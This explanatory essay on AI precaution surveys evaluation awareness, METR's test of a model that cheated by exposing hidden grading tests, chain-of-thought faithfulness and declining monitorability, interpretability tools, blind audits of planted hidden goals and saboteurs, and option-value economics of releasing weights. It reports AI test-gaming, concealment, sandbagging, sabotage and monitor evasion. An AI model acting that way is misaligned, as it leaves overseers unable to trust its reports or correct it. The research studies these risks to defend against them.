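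*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. Each model read 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and answered up to five questions about each record, such as whether the exchange was an evaluation. A model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest within each of the three commercial families (Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's).

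These scores show how well models can judge whether a session is real use when asked, but not whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. The records of real use came from public sources and may not resemble any company's actual traffic. Li and colleagues also found that style misled the models, all of which tended to judge sessions with Anthropic's Claude models as more like real use, regardless of content.

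Another approach is to read a model's chain of thought, the text in which many recent models work through a task before answering. This text sometimes includes a remark that the task is probably a test. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during the training of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), by contrast, the rate stayed below 5% under every condition for 11 of 15 models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports extremely low rates, but treats them as a minimum because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

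Evidence from inside the models gives that caution some support. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models could separate test prompts from ordinary ones fairly well in all six. The models therefore contain information that distinguishes the two, though they may not use it.

The important question is whether models behave differently when they recognise a test, and the evidence is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Schoen and colleagues, who inserted or removed remarks about being tested in a model's chain of thought and found that this changed how often the model took covert actions. When Anthropic suppressed such remarks in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by adjusting its internal activity, the model in some cases showed more misbehaviour in scenarios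 designed to elicit it. However, Knecht and colleagues made similar insertions and removals in open-weight models in 2026 and found at most small effects on the models' answers. These results may not conflict, since the experiments used different models and looked at different behaviour. But a developer cannot assume that recognising a test has little effect on its own model's behaviour.

According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside organisation declined to assess one model's alignment (roughly, whether it pursues the aims its developers intend) because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. Li and colleagues recommend the less drastic step of publishing each test's results with a measure of how recognisable the test is. Readers would then know which results to distrust, but not how the model behaves when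 it takes the situation to be real.

### Three scores for one model

A test of ability can fail even when nobody doubts that the model is trying. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the secret tests used for marking. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR therefore had to decide what to do with the results of such attempts, and the choice made an enormous difference:

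| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's normal practice) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not regard any of these as a robust measurement, though each treatment has some justification. Cheating does not show whether a model could do the task honestly, and finding the hidden answers itself takes considerable skill in software engineering. Discarding the attempts avoids the question, but it left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

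METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared with it and the long-term trend in AI abilities. This approach is reasonable, but an assessor who falls back on the trend will tend to miss a model that departs from it, and precautionary tests are most needed for such models.

Secrecy also makes a model's risks harder to assess. METR depended on OpenAI for access and information, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. It also acknowledges that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

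METR also found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had detected cheating and attempts to conceal it, so it would probably have noticed something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary testing before release cannot show whether such a model behaves better or hides its misbehaviour, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

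### How much evidence should policy wait for?

Governments have to decide what to require of developers while the evidence is incomplete, a predicament Bengio and colleagues call the *evidence dilemma*. A government that acts early may entrench rules that are ineffective or even harmful, but if it waits for conclusive evidence, people may suffer harm that it could have prevented. Waiting is a particular problem with AI because the best systems improve from month to month, while researchers need longer to study their effects and legislators typically need years to pass a major law.

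Some politicians have responded to the dilemma by asking for proof. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that the state's approach had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill had complained that little scientific evidence showed advanced models causing mass casualties.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that the available evidence is a biased sample. Companies have little reason to publish embarrassing findings. After Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft patched the problem but never issued a public report on its causes. Lawyers even advise companies not to write dangers down, because the documents may be used in court. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and many of them have worked for AI companies or received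 funding from them.

They also complain that a good record is weak evidence about the risk of an unprecedented disaster. They point out that the space shuttle *Challenger* had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it in 1986, and that those successes helped engineers to disregard warnings. The rule of three is too rough for so few trials, but by the exact formula, nine successful launches rule out only failure rates above about 28%.

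Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's use of doubt to delay action. The comparison proves little about AI. By 1965, when a doctor was asking Congress not to act without better evidence, scientists had been investigating smoking and lung cancer for some two decades. No similar body of evidence exists for or against the risk of AI-assisted pathogens. People can also sincerely ask for evidence because acting has downsides. AEI insists that a decision-maker facing true uncertainty must consider the worst outcome of withholding a technology, including lost benefits, as well as the worst outcome of releasing it.

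Casper and colleagues also distinguish between two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with their systems, such as by banning the release of certain models. *Process* rules govern how developers go about their work, such as by requiring them to register large models, commission independent risk assessments or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, since these produce the missing evidence and the burden on developers is mostly paperwork.

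Casper and colleagues expect that developers may find even these duties burdensome, and reply that the leading companies have already promised to do much of the same work voluntarily. This reply is weaker for small developers, who have made no such promises and have fewer staff to do the work. Opponents may also fear that the information would lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that if it did, it would be because the evidence had persuaded people, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

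One of Casper and colleagues' main targets was a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, who wrote that "highly committal" policy should require a high standard of evidence about the risks. Casper's group found the article's proposals too vague and complained that five of its authors had not disclosed their ties to AI companies. A later version acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations without naming them. Those ties are a reason to read the article's argument closely, but they don't refute it.

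The two sides have since come to sound more alike. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, argue that evidence should inform policy and that policy should help generate evidence. They suggest that when experts disagree about a kind of risk, policymakers can treat the disagreement as a reason to look for faster ways to get evidence. Casper and colleagues would have little reason to object to that. The two sides still disagree mainly about whether a government may impose a costly restriction before the evidence arrives.

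The developer with the pathogen tests could follow process rules by registering its model, publishing its results and inviting outside assessors, and still not know whether to release the weights. Compulsory tests would have the same weaknesses as voluntary ones. There might be too few of them, they might not resemble real use, and the model might detect that it is being tested. Incident reports avoid some of these problems because they come from real use, but they can begin only once people are using the model, and by then any published weights can no longer be recalled.

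## What current explanation methods can and cannot show

If the developer understood its model as well as an engineer understands steel, it could settle the pathogen question without testing every possible request. Explanation methods are attempts to gain some of that understanding. They include any technique meant to show why a model produced an output or what it computes internally.

An explanation could reduce the need for precaution if it met three conditions. First, it would have to be faithful, meaning that it identifies what actually caused the output. A convincing account unrelated to the computation would only make the developer overconfident. Second, it would have to cover enough of the model's behaviour, since knowing how a model multiplies two numbers does not help anyone predict how it will answer a question about viruses. Third, it would have to give grounds for concluding that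 a dangerous tendency is absent. This is the hardest condition to meet, because a method that finds no such tendency may have missed one, and the developer needs to know how often that happens.

### Scores for the parts of an input

Feature attribution methods give each part of an input a score for how much it contributed to the output. People mostly use them on models that make a single prediction, such as whether a borrower will default. The best-known method, SHAP, bases its scores on Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's winnings among its players.

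Suppose a developer's filter rates how dangerous each request is on a scale from 0 to 1. A request with neither "virus" nor "grow" gets 0.1. Adding only "virus" raises this to 0.3, adding only "grow" leaves it at 0.1, and adding both raises it to 0.9. To divide the increase of 0.8 between the two words, SHAP adds them in every possible order and averages what each contributes. "Virus" adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, so its score is 0.5. "Grow" adds nothing if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its score is 0.3. Ten words have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so in practice software estimates the average.

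The two scores add up to exactly 0.8, a property called completeness. SHAP is also linear, which means that if a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the score it would have had on its own. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a method with both properties can be no better than random guessing at showing how the output would change if an input changed.

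If a model has only one input, completeness forces that input's score to equal the model's output for this case minus its average output. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, gives the average applicant a 50% chance of approval, and gives Maria 50% too. Her income gets a score of zero, which means only that her chance is average. The score would be the same whether a slightly higher income would sharply raise her chance, lower it, or leave it unchanged, but she might wrongly conclude from the zero that earning more would make no difference.

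Bilodeau and colleagues generalised this to models with many inputs. Whichever two behaviours a user wants to tell apart, there are models that differ in exactly that respect and still get the same score. In statistical terms, a test based on the scores always satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity here is the rate at which the test is guaranteed to detect that an input matters, and specificity is the rate at which it is guaranteed to report that an input does not matter when that is true. If the test has a guaranteed detection rate of 90%, there are models for which it flags an irrelevant input about 90% of the time or more. A user could do as well by guessing at random without looking at the model.

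This is a worst case, and explanation methods might work better on the models people actually train. So Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, and found that SHAP and a similar method, Integrated Gradients, still performed about as well as guessing. Some simpler methods did better on tables of data, but none clearly beat guessing on images. In one analysis of clinical trials, researchers made the mistake of taking Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

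The theorem is several years old and does not cover every use of attribution. For example, it requires inputs that can take more than a few values, so it does not directly apply to a word that is either present or absent. It also requires a model flexible enough to represent fairly simple bent lines. Large neural networks easily meet that requirement, and more recent models are even larger.

Even faithful scores would explain only one output at a time. Scores for the prompts that testers have tried give no grounds for predicting how the model would respond to others. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users decide exactly what they want to know and then run the model many times with altered inputs. This is good advice, but it means the developer is relying on testing again.

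### Reading a model's chain of thought

A chain of thought seems much closer to what the developer needs, because it is in ordinary language and comes with the answer. To test whether it is faithful, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

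Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this experiment in 2025 with six kinds of hint, and *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases in which it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China, did so in 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed explanation was not evidence of honesty. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used the hints more but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

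Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions, which gave him 10,276 answers that had switched to the hinted option. On average the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, but the rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. The number of weights in use had little to do with it. The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

| What the hint told the model | Switched answers for which the chain of thought acknowledged it |
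|---|---|
| It had picked this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% |
| An answer key attached to the question lists this option | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% |

The models were better at reporting hints that involved breaking rules than hints that relied on social pressure. This is somewhat reassuring for developers who read chains of thought to look for wrongdoing, but less so for those who want to know whether a model is telling users what they want to hear. The sixth hint, which only changed the order of the options, switched too few answers to compare.

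These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, almost twice Chen's figure, while Chua and Evans (2025) reported 59% in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* Young thinks his hints were easier to notice, his definition of acknowledgement was broader, and the model may have changed since the earlier test. His overall average across models was also 69.7% with one automatic grader and 82.6% with another. Comparisons within one study are more reliable. For example, Chua and Evans found that an older DeepSeek model without reasoning training described the influence of such cues only 7% of the time, compared with 59% for R1, which suggests that this training helps.

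Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports it on standard, unaltered test questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies it with different reasoning each time. If a model answers yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, its stated reasons cannot all have produced the answers.

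Even a faithful chain of thought is little use to people who see only the final answer, because the answer often leaves out what influenced it. Young also searched for keywords related to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a chain of thought can be incomplete and still reveal a dangerous plan. About forty researchers from rival companies, government institutes and universities wrote the paper. They use "monitorability" to mean whether an overseer can detect misbehaviour by reading the text, which requires less than full faithfulness.

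Their main reason for optimism is that most current models are transformers. For each word it writes, a transformer passes information through a fixed series of layers, from first to last. A result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes it down and reads it. A calculation with too many steps for one pass through the layers therefore has to go through the chain of thought, much as a person doing long multiplication writes down intermediate results. So if a harmful act takes a lot of planning, some of the planning should appear in the text.

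Korbak and colleagues warn that the text might contain only the innocent part of the reasoning, and that some dangerous tasks may need little reasoning at all. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning anyway, but later models might lose this tendency. They conclude that monitoring can catch some misbehaviour but is not, by itself, strong evidence of safety. In the pathogen case, for example, a model that has memorised a dangerous laboratory procedure may be able to reproduce it without first writing an incriminating plan.

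They also warned that monitorability could be fragile. Training that rewards only correct results might let the text drift from readable English, and training that rewards acceptable-looking reasoning might teach a model to write what its graders like. New architectures might do more of their reasoning without text. The paper recommends that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and take them into account, for instance by going back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability declines during training. Measurement need not take many resources. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having an ordinary language model grade the text for legibility and coverage, though a grader that sees only the text can't easily tell what a model has left out.

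Fourteen months after the warning, monitorability had declined in one of the most capable models on the market. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra in September, acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model's documentation describes a "substantial" decrease across most output lengths. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded.

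OpenAI says that these results come mostly from such tests, and that Astra otherwise breaks safety and security rules less often than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Astra may be both better behaved and harder to check. But if the flagging method relies partly on the chain of thought, a less revealing chain of thought would lower the count even if behaviour had not improved. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models besides reading their reasoning.

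Astra also uses a looped transformer, which can pass information through the same layers several times before writing the next word, so it can do more computation without producing text. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less alarmed about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, a fellow signatory of the 2025 paper, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

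### Studying the computation itself

Researchers can also study activations, the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer. This work, called mechanistic interpretability, does not depend on what the model writes about itself. One difficulty is that a large model represents each word in each layer as a list of thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning.

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to sort this out. It learns a large dictionary of patterns and rewrites each list of activations *x* as a sum of a few of them:

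x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a pattern from the dictionary and each *f* is how strongly that pattern is present. Training keeps the sum close to *x* and penalises using many patterns at once, so almost all the *f*s are zero for any given word. Researchers then look at the texts in which a pattern appears and name it, for example "AI regulation". They call these named patterns features. The names are guesses, and the sum never matches *x* exactly, so the features will not show a dangerous computation if it is in the part left over.

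A list of features doesn't show how the model uses them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore distinguishes features from circuits, which are accounts of how parts of a model interact to produce some behaviour. An attribution graph describes a circuit for a single prompt. To build one, researchers replace some of the model's components with a stand-in built from features, then trace how much each active feature contributes to later ones and to the output. If someone asks for the capital of the country that contains Kyoto, the graph might have an arrow from "Kyoto" to "Japan" and another from "Japan" to "Tokyo". Researchers can check this by suppressing the "Japan" feature in the real model and seeing whether the answer changes. This test provides much better evidence that the graph is faithful to the model than a plausible story does, but only for that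 question.

An explanation may also be only one of many that fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, a function whose output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could check every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. They also found more than 500 consistent ways per circuit, on average, to interpret the units as logical operations such as AND and OR, which made over 45,000 interpretations in all. As they enlarged the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000.

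Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a language model is very different from a network that computes XOR, and they found fewer explanations when they trained one network on several tasks at once. But they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why it would. They also consider whether the problem matters, since a practical user may not care which explanation is true if they all make the same predictions.

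This seems right for XOR, because there are only four combinations of inputs and a perfect circuit handles all of them correctly. But nobody can check an explanation of a language model against every prompt. Two explanations could give the same predictions for every prompt researchers have tried but different predictions for a request no one has thought of, and precaution is largely about such requests. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that this happens. It reports that circuits from different variants of the same task can have few connections in common, and that a circuit from one variant may reproduce the model's behaviour on another poorly. An explanation of how a model answers one kind of biology question could therefore be wrong for a slightly different kind.

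In July 2026 Anthropic published a method that covers more of a model's behaviour. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a model's activations dispose it to say, whether or not it goes on to say them. The researchers measured how a small change in the activations *h* at layer ℓ affects the final layer, then averaged over word positions and a thousand prompts:

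J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ]

Averaging separates what an activation generally makes the model more likely to output from its effect in one particular context. To read a new activation, the method multiplies it by the averaged matrix and uses the model's own final step to turn the result into a ranked list of words.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it wrote only the count, but the lens also showed "halfway", "done" and "consciousness". In safety tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", a sign of evaluation awareness. When the researchers removed the corresponding activations, the model showed some malicious tendencies that it had otherwise concealed. The lens also showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model that the researchers had trained to write malicious code. *J-Space*, an independent account of the method, reproduces a small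 example on an open model.

These activations seem to be part of the model's reasoning, since it struggled with complex problems when the researchers suppressed them. But it could still write fluently and draw many inferences automatically, so much of its computation happens elsewhere. The lens's readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and its basic version shows only concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary. The researchers describe it as approximate and incomplete. If the word "pathogen" never appeared, the developer would not know whether the model had no such plan or the lens had missed it.

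People in the field disagree about how far interpretability research can go. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is a prominent optimist, and Korbak and colleagues cite him to support the claim that many risks from advanced AI agents would be much easier to address if people could interpret those agents. Optimists can also cite the Jacobian lens, which revealed signs of concealment that neither the models' answers nor ordinary tests had shown. But Korbak and colleagues also think that reliable, practical tools for overseeing such agents will require further research breakthroughs. Neel Nanda, who studies interpretability at Google DeepMind, and several Anthropic researchers signed that assessment. Sceptics worry that a method can keep producing striking discoveries without anyone knowing what share of the dangerous mechanisms it finds.

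### Blind audits

One way to estimate that share is to hide a flaw in a model and see whether people who don't know what it is can find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers, and trained it not to reveal this. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. This is encouraging, but the experiment tested only one flaw in one model, and the teams knew there was something to find. In another 2025 experiment, by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only exchange messages with the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

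Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, in copies of an open-weight model. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to disclose it, producing 56 models. The agent, which ran on one of Anthropic's smaller models, questioned each model at length and then submitted ten guesses. An audit counted as a success if any of the guesses was right.

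The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using only ordinary conversation. Its highest success rate was 58.0%, with a tool that had another AI model write many varied openings for the target model to continue. Tools that examined the model's internals were less useful. Sparse autoencoders made little difference overall, and one technique that altered the model's activations to make it more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the models' outputs then described faults the models did not have.

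The internal methods had some successes. In one group of models, the agent discovered a hidden hostility to AI regulation in one of 16 attempts by conversation alone and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, but two tools that did not look inside the model succeeded 15 times. In another case, the autoencoder pointed to the right subject, programming competitions, but the agent never worked out that the model was cheating on test cases. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a tool can produce good evidence that an auditor fails to use. A more capable agent or a human expert might therefore learn more from the same tools.

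The agent's success depended even more on how the researchers had planted the flaw. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and then had more effective training against confessing. Flaws that develop during ordinary training could be even harder to find, because they might be more spread out in the model, while planted flaws tend to leave a compact trace.

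All 56 models had planted flaws, so the experiment did not measure how often an auditor raises a false alarm. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, did include two models that were not saboteurs. Anthropic had audited Claude Opus 4 before its release, as *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes, and has done the same for later models. Treutlein and colleagues tested whether such an audit would detect a model trying to sabotage the company. They trained three other models to do so, for instance by deleting data or breaking code.

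An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of conversations with each of five models, three of which were saboteurs. A human auditor had two hours to study the results and classified all five models correctly. He was more than 97% confident about the saboteurs and gave each innocent model a less than 50% chance of being one. The agent, working alone, identified only one saboteur. It had found incriminating conversations with the other two, but these got lost when it averaged and summarised thousands of transcripts.

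The main limitation, which Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge in their title, is that the saboteurs were overt. Nobody had trained them to conceal what they were doing, and one even wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. There were also only three saboteurs. By the formula behind the rule of three, finding all three rules out only miss rates above about 63% at 95% confidence, even for saboteurs this careless.

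A developer can use the success rate of an audit to work out how much a clean result should reassure it. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a hidden tendency like those in AuditBench, and its auditors find 58% of such tendencies and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the remaining probability is

(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 4.5%.

If auditors find only 22.2% of flaws, as on the hardest models, a clean audit lowers an initial 10% probability of a flaw to 8%. If they found 99%, it would fall to about 0.1%, which might well change a decision about release. The developer could estimate its own auditors' success rate by planting flaws in copies of its model, but the estimate would hold only for flaws similar to those it planted. It would also have to choose the initial probability, and its ambiguous pathogen tests give it little basis for choosing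 10%.

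## The case for waiting when a decision cannot be undone

A developer that cannot tell today whether its model is dangerous may be able to tell in a year, after its auditors have had more time and researchers elsewhere have studied similar models. If it publishes the weights now, that knowledge will come too late to change the decision. In the 1970s, economists worked out the value of keeping such a decision open. Their argument applies even to someone who cares only about average results.

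### Quasi-option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied a planner who can develop a piece of wild land now or later. She does not yet know how much people will come to value the wilderness, and she cannot restore it once she has built on it. The usual appraisal compares the average costs and benefits of building now with those of leaving the land alone. Arrow and Fisher showed that this comparison is biased towards building if she expects to learn more, because it ignores that she can use the new information only if she waits. She can then build if the wilderness turns out to matter little, or preserve it if it turns out to matter a great deal. Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, developed the same idea.

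Arrow and Fisher called the missing amount *quasi-option value*. To define it for the developer, let *v* be the net value of publishing the weights next year, which is positive if the model is safe and negative if it is dangerous. Not publishing is worth zero. Then

quasi-option value = E[max(v, 0)] − max(E[v], 0)

where E is the average over the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. In the first term, the developer finds out what *v* is and publishes only if it is positive. In the second, it has to decide on the average alone. The difference cannot be negative, because a developer can always ignore what it learns, and it is zero if nothing the developer could learn would change its decision. The OECD accordingly lists three conditions for quasi-option value: the future is uncertain, the action is irreversible, and delay offers a chance to learn.

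### The release decision in numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an open-weight release brings benefits of 10 in each of two years. There is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case an open release in either year causes harm of 80 in the second year.

| Plan | If the model is safe (80%) | If it is dangerous (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 20 | −60 | 4 |
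| Wait, learn the truth, publish only if safe | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Wait, learn nothing, publish anyway | 10 | −70 | −6 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Offer hosted access now, withdraw it if the model is dangerous | 20 | 10 | 18 |

Publishing now is worth 4 and never publishing is worth 0, so publishing now looks better if those are the only options compared. But if the developer will know the truth by next year, waiting is worth 8, even though it gives up a year of benefits. If the developer will not learn anything, waiting is worth 0, because publishing next year would lose 6 on average and the developer would do better not to publish at all. The quasi-option value is the difference between these two values of waiting, 8 − 0 = 8.

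*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that this differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole. A developer that expected to learn nothing would publish now and get 4. With the prospect of learning, its best plan is worth 8, so the information is worth 4 to it.

With these benefits and harms, publishing now has a positive average value as long as the chance of danger is below 25%, but waiting is better once the chance exceeds about 14%. The argument for waiting therefore changes the decision only between those figures, where a developer that considered just the average value of publishing now would publish when it should wait.

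Hosted access is better than both plans, because the developer gets the first year's benefits and still avoids the harm. This assumes that hosting is as useful as open weights, which many researchers would dispute. If hosting were worth less, the developer could host the model for a year and then publish the weights if they proved safe. That would be worth 8 plus the value of the year of hosting, which is still better than doing nothing for a year. The example also assumes that the developer can withdraw the model before any harm occurs, but as the Medicare breach showed, an AI agent can act in an outside system weeks before its developer notices.

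### What an imperfect test is worth

No existing test or audit would tell the developer the truth for certain. Suppose instead that its test catches a dangerous model with probability *q* and never flags a safe one. If the developer waits and publishes after a pass, it gains 10 whenever the model is safe and loses 70 whenever the test misses a danger. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × (1 − q) × 70 = 8 − 14(1 − q)

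Waiting is worth more than the 4 from publishing now only if *q* is above about 0.71. The best tool in the AuditBench experiment succeeded in 58% of audits, and waiting for a test of that quality would be worth only 2.1. If the developer had to choose between publishing now and waiting for such a test, it should publish now.

The condition is easier to interpret in a more general form. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, waiting for a pass beats publishing now when

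p × q × 70 > 10

The left side is the chance that waiting uncovers a danger, multiplied by the net loss this avoids, and the right side is the year of benefits that waiting gives up. Opacity may raise *p*, because a developer that does not understand its model has less reason to dismiss the danger. It also lowers *q*, because the developer's tests are more likely to miss the danger. If *p* doubles while *q* halves, the advantage of waiting over publishing now stays the same.

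The best decision changes if the chance of danger is 40% and the test catches half of dangerous models. Publishing now would lose 12 on average. Waiting and publishing only if the model passes would lose 8, because a model that passed would still have a 25% chance of being dangerous. The developer should therefore not publish the weights in either year. Waiting can be of little use for an opaque model because the developer would not learn enough to justify a release.

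The value of hosted access depends much less on the quality of the test. With the 58% test, it would be about 12. With no test, the developer could host the model for one year, switch it off and keep 10.

Oddly, with these numbers, a developer with a very poor test has a reason to publish this year but not next year, because a later release brings half the benefits and, by assumption, all of the harm. Waiting would be worth more if a later release did less harm, for instance because hospitals had better vaccines by then.

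### Learning from time or from use

Publishing weights is a yes-or-no decision, but a society can adopt AI to any degree. Hanemann warned that some of his conclusions change when the choice is a matter of degree. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, however, concludes that the case for holding back applies more widely than economists had generally recognised. That case fails if people are very unwilling to accept less now in exchange for more later.

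*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one, such as generative AI. The new technology makes output grow faster, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be proportional to how capable the technology has become. People learn about the danger simply as time passes, because each year without a disaster makes it a little less likely that there will ever be one.

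Under these assumptions, society should adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up only when it is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the technology has a 20% chance of being disastrous, the disaster would take 20 years on average to appear, and half the sectors using the technology could not stop using it. After 20 years without a disaster, that 20% chance would fall to about 8%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points.

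A more beneficial technology can warrant slower adoption for two reasons. A technology that improves faster does more damage if it goes wrong. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses only a small share of them. However, if the damage in a sector would be smaller than what the technology produces there, faster growth justifies faster adoption. Faster adoption can also be best if rules or safeguards can prevent misuse. The 40 and 60 years are not forecasts, because they depend on assumptions such as the 20%, which is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts.

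Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too soon, because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it first in the wrong sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. They suggest that a regulator could let low-risk sectors adopt the technology and make the most dangerous ones wait until the risk has fallen.

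The case for waiting depends on people learning about the danger without using the technology. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) write in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher made the same assumption about wild land, that the information arrives whether or not anyone builds there. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) asks what happens if people can discover AI's harms only by using it.

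His model has two periods. Using AI brings a benefit *b* in each period and, if AI is harmful, damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The more widely people use it in the first period, the more likely they are to discover the harm before the second. If they can stop when they discover it, a planner should adopt AI fully as long as the probability of harm is below

(1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

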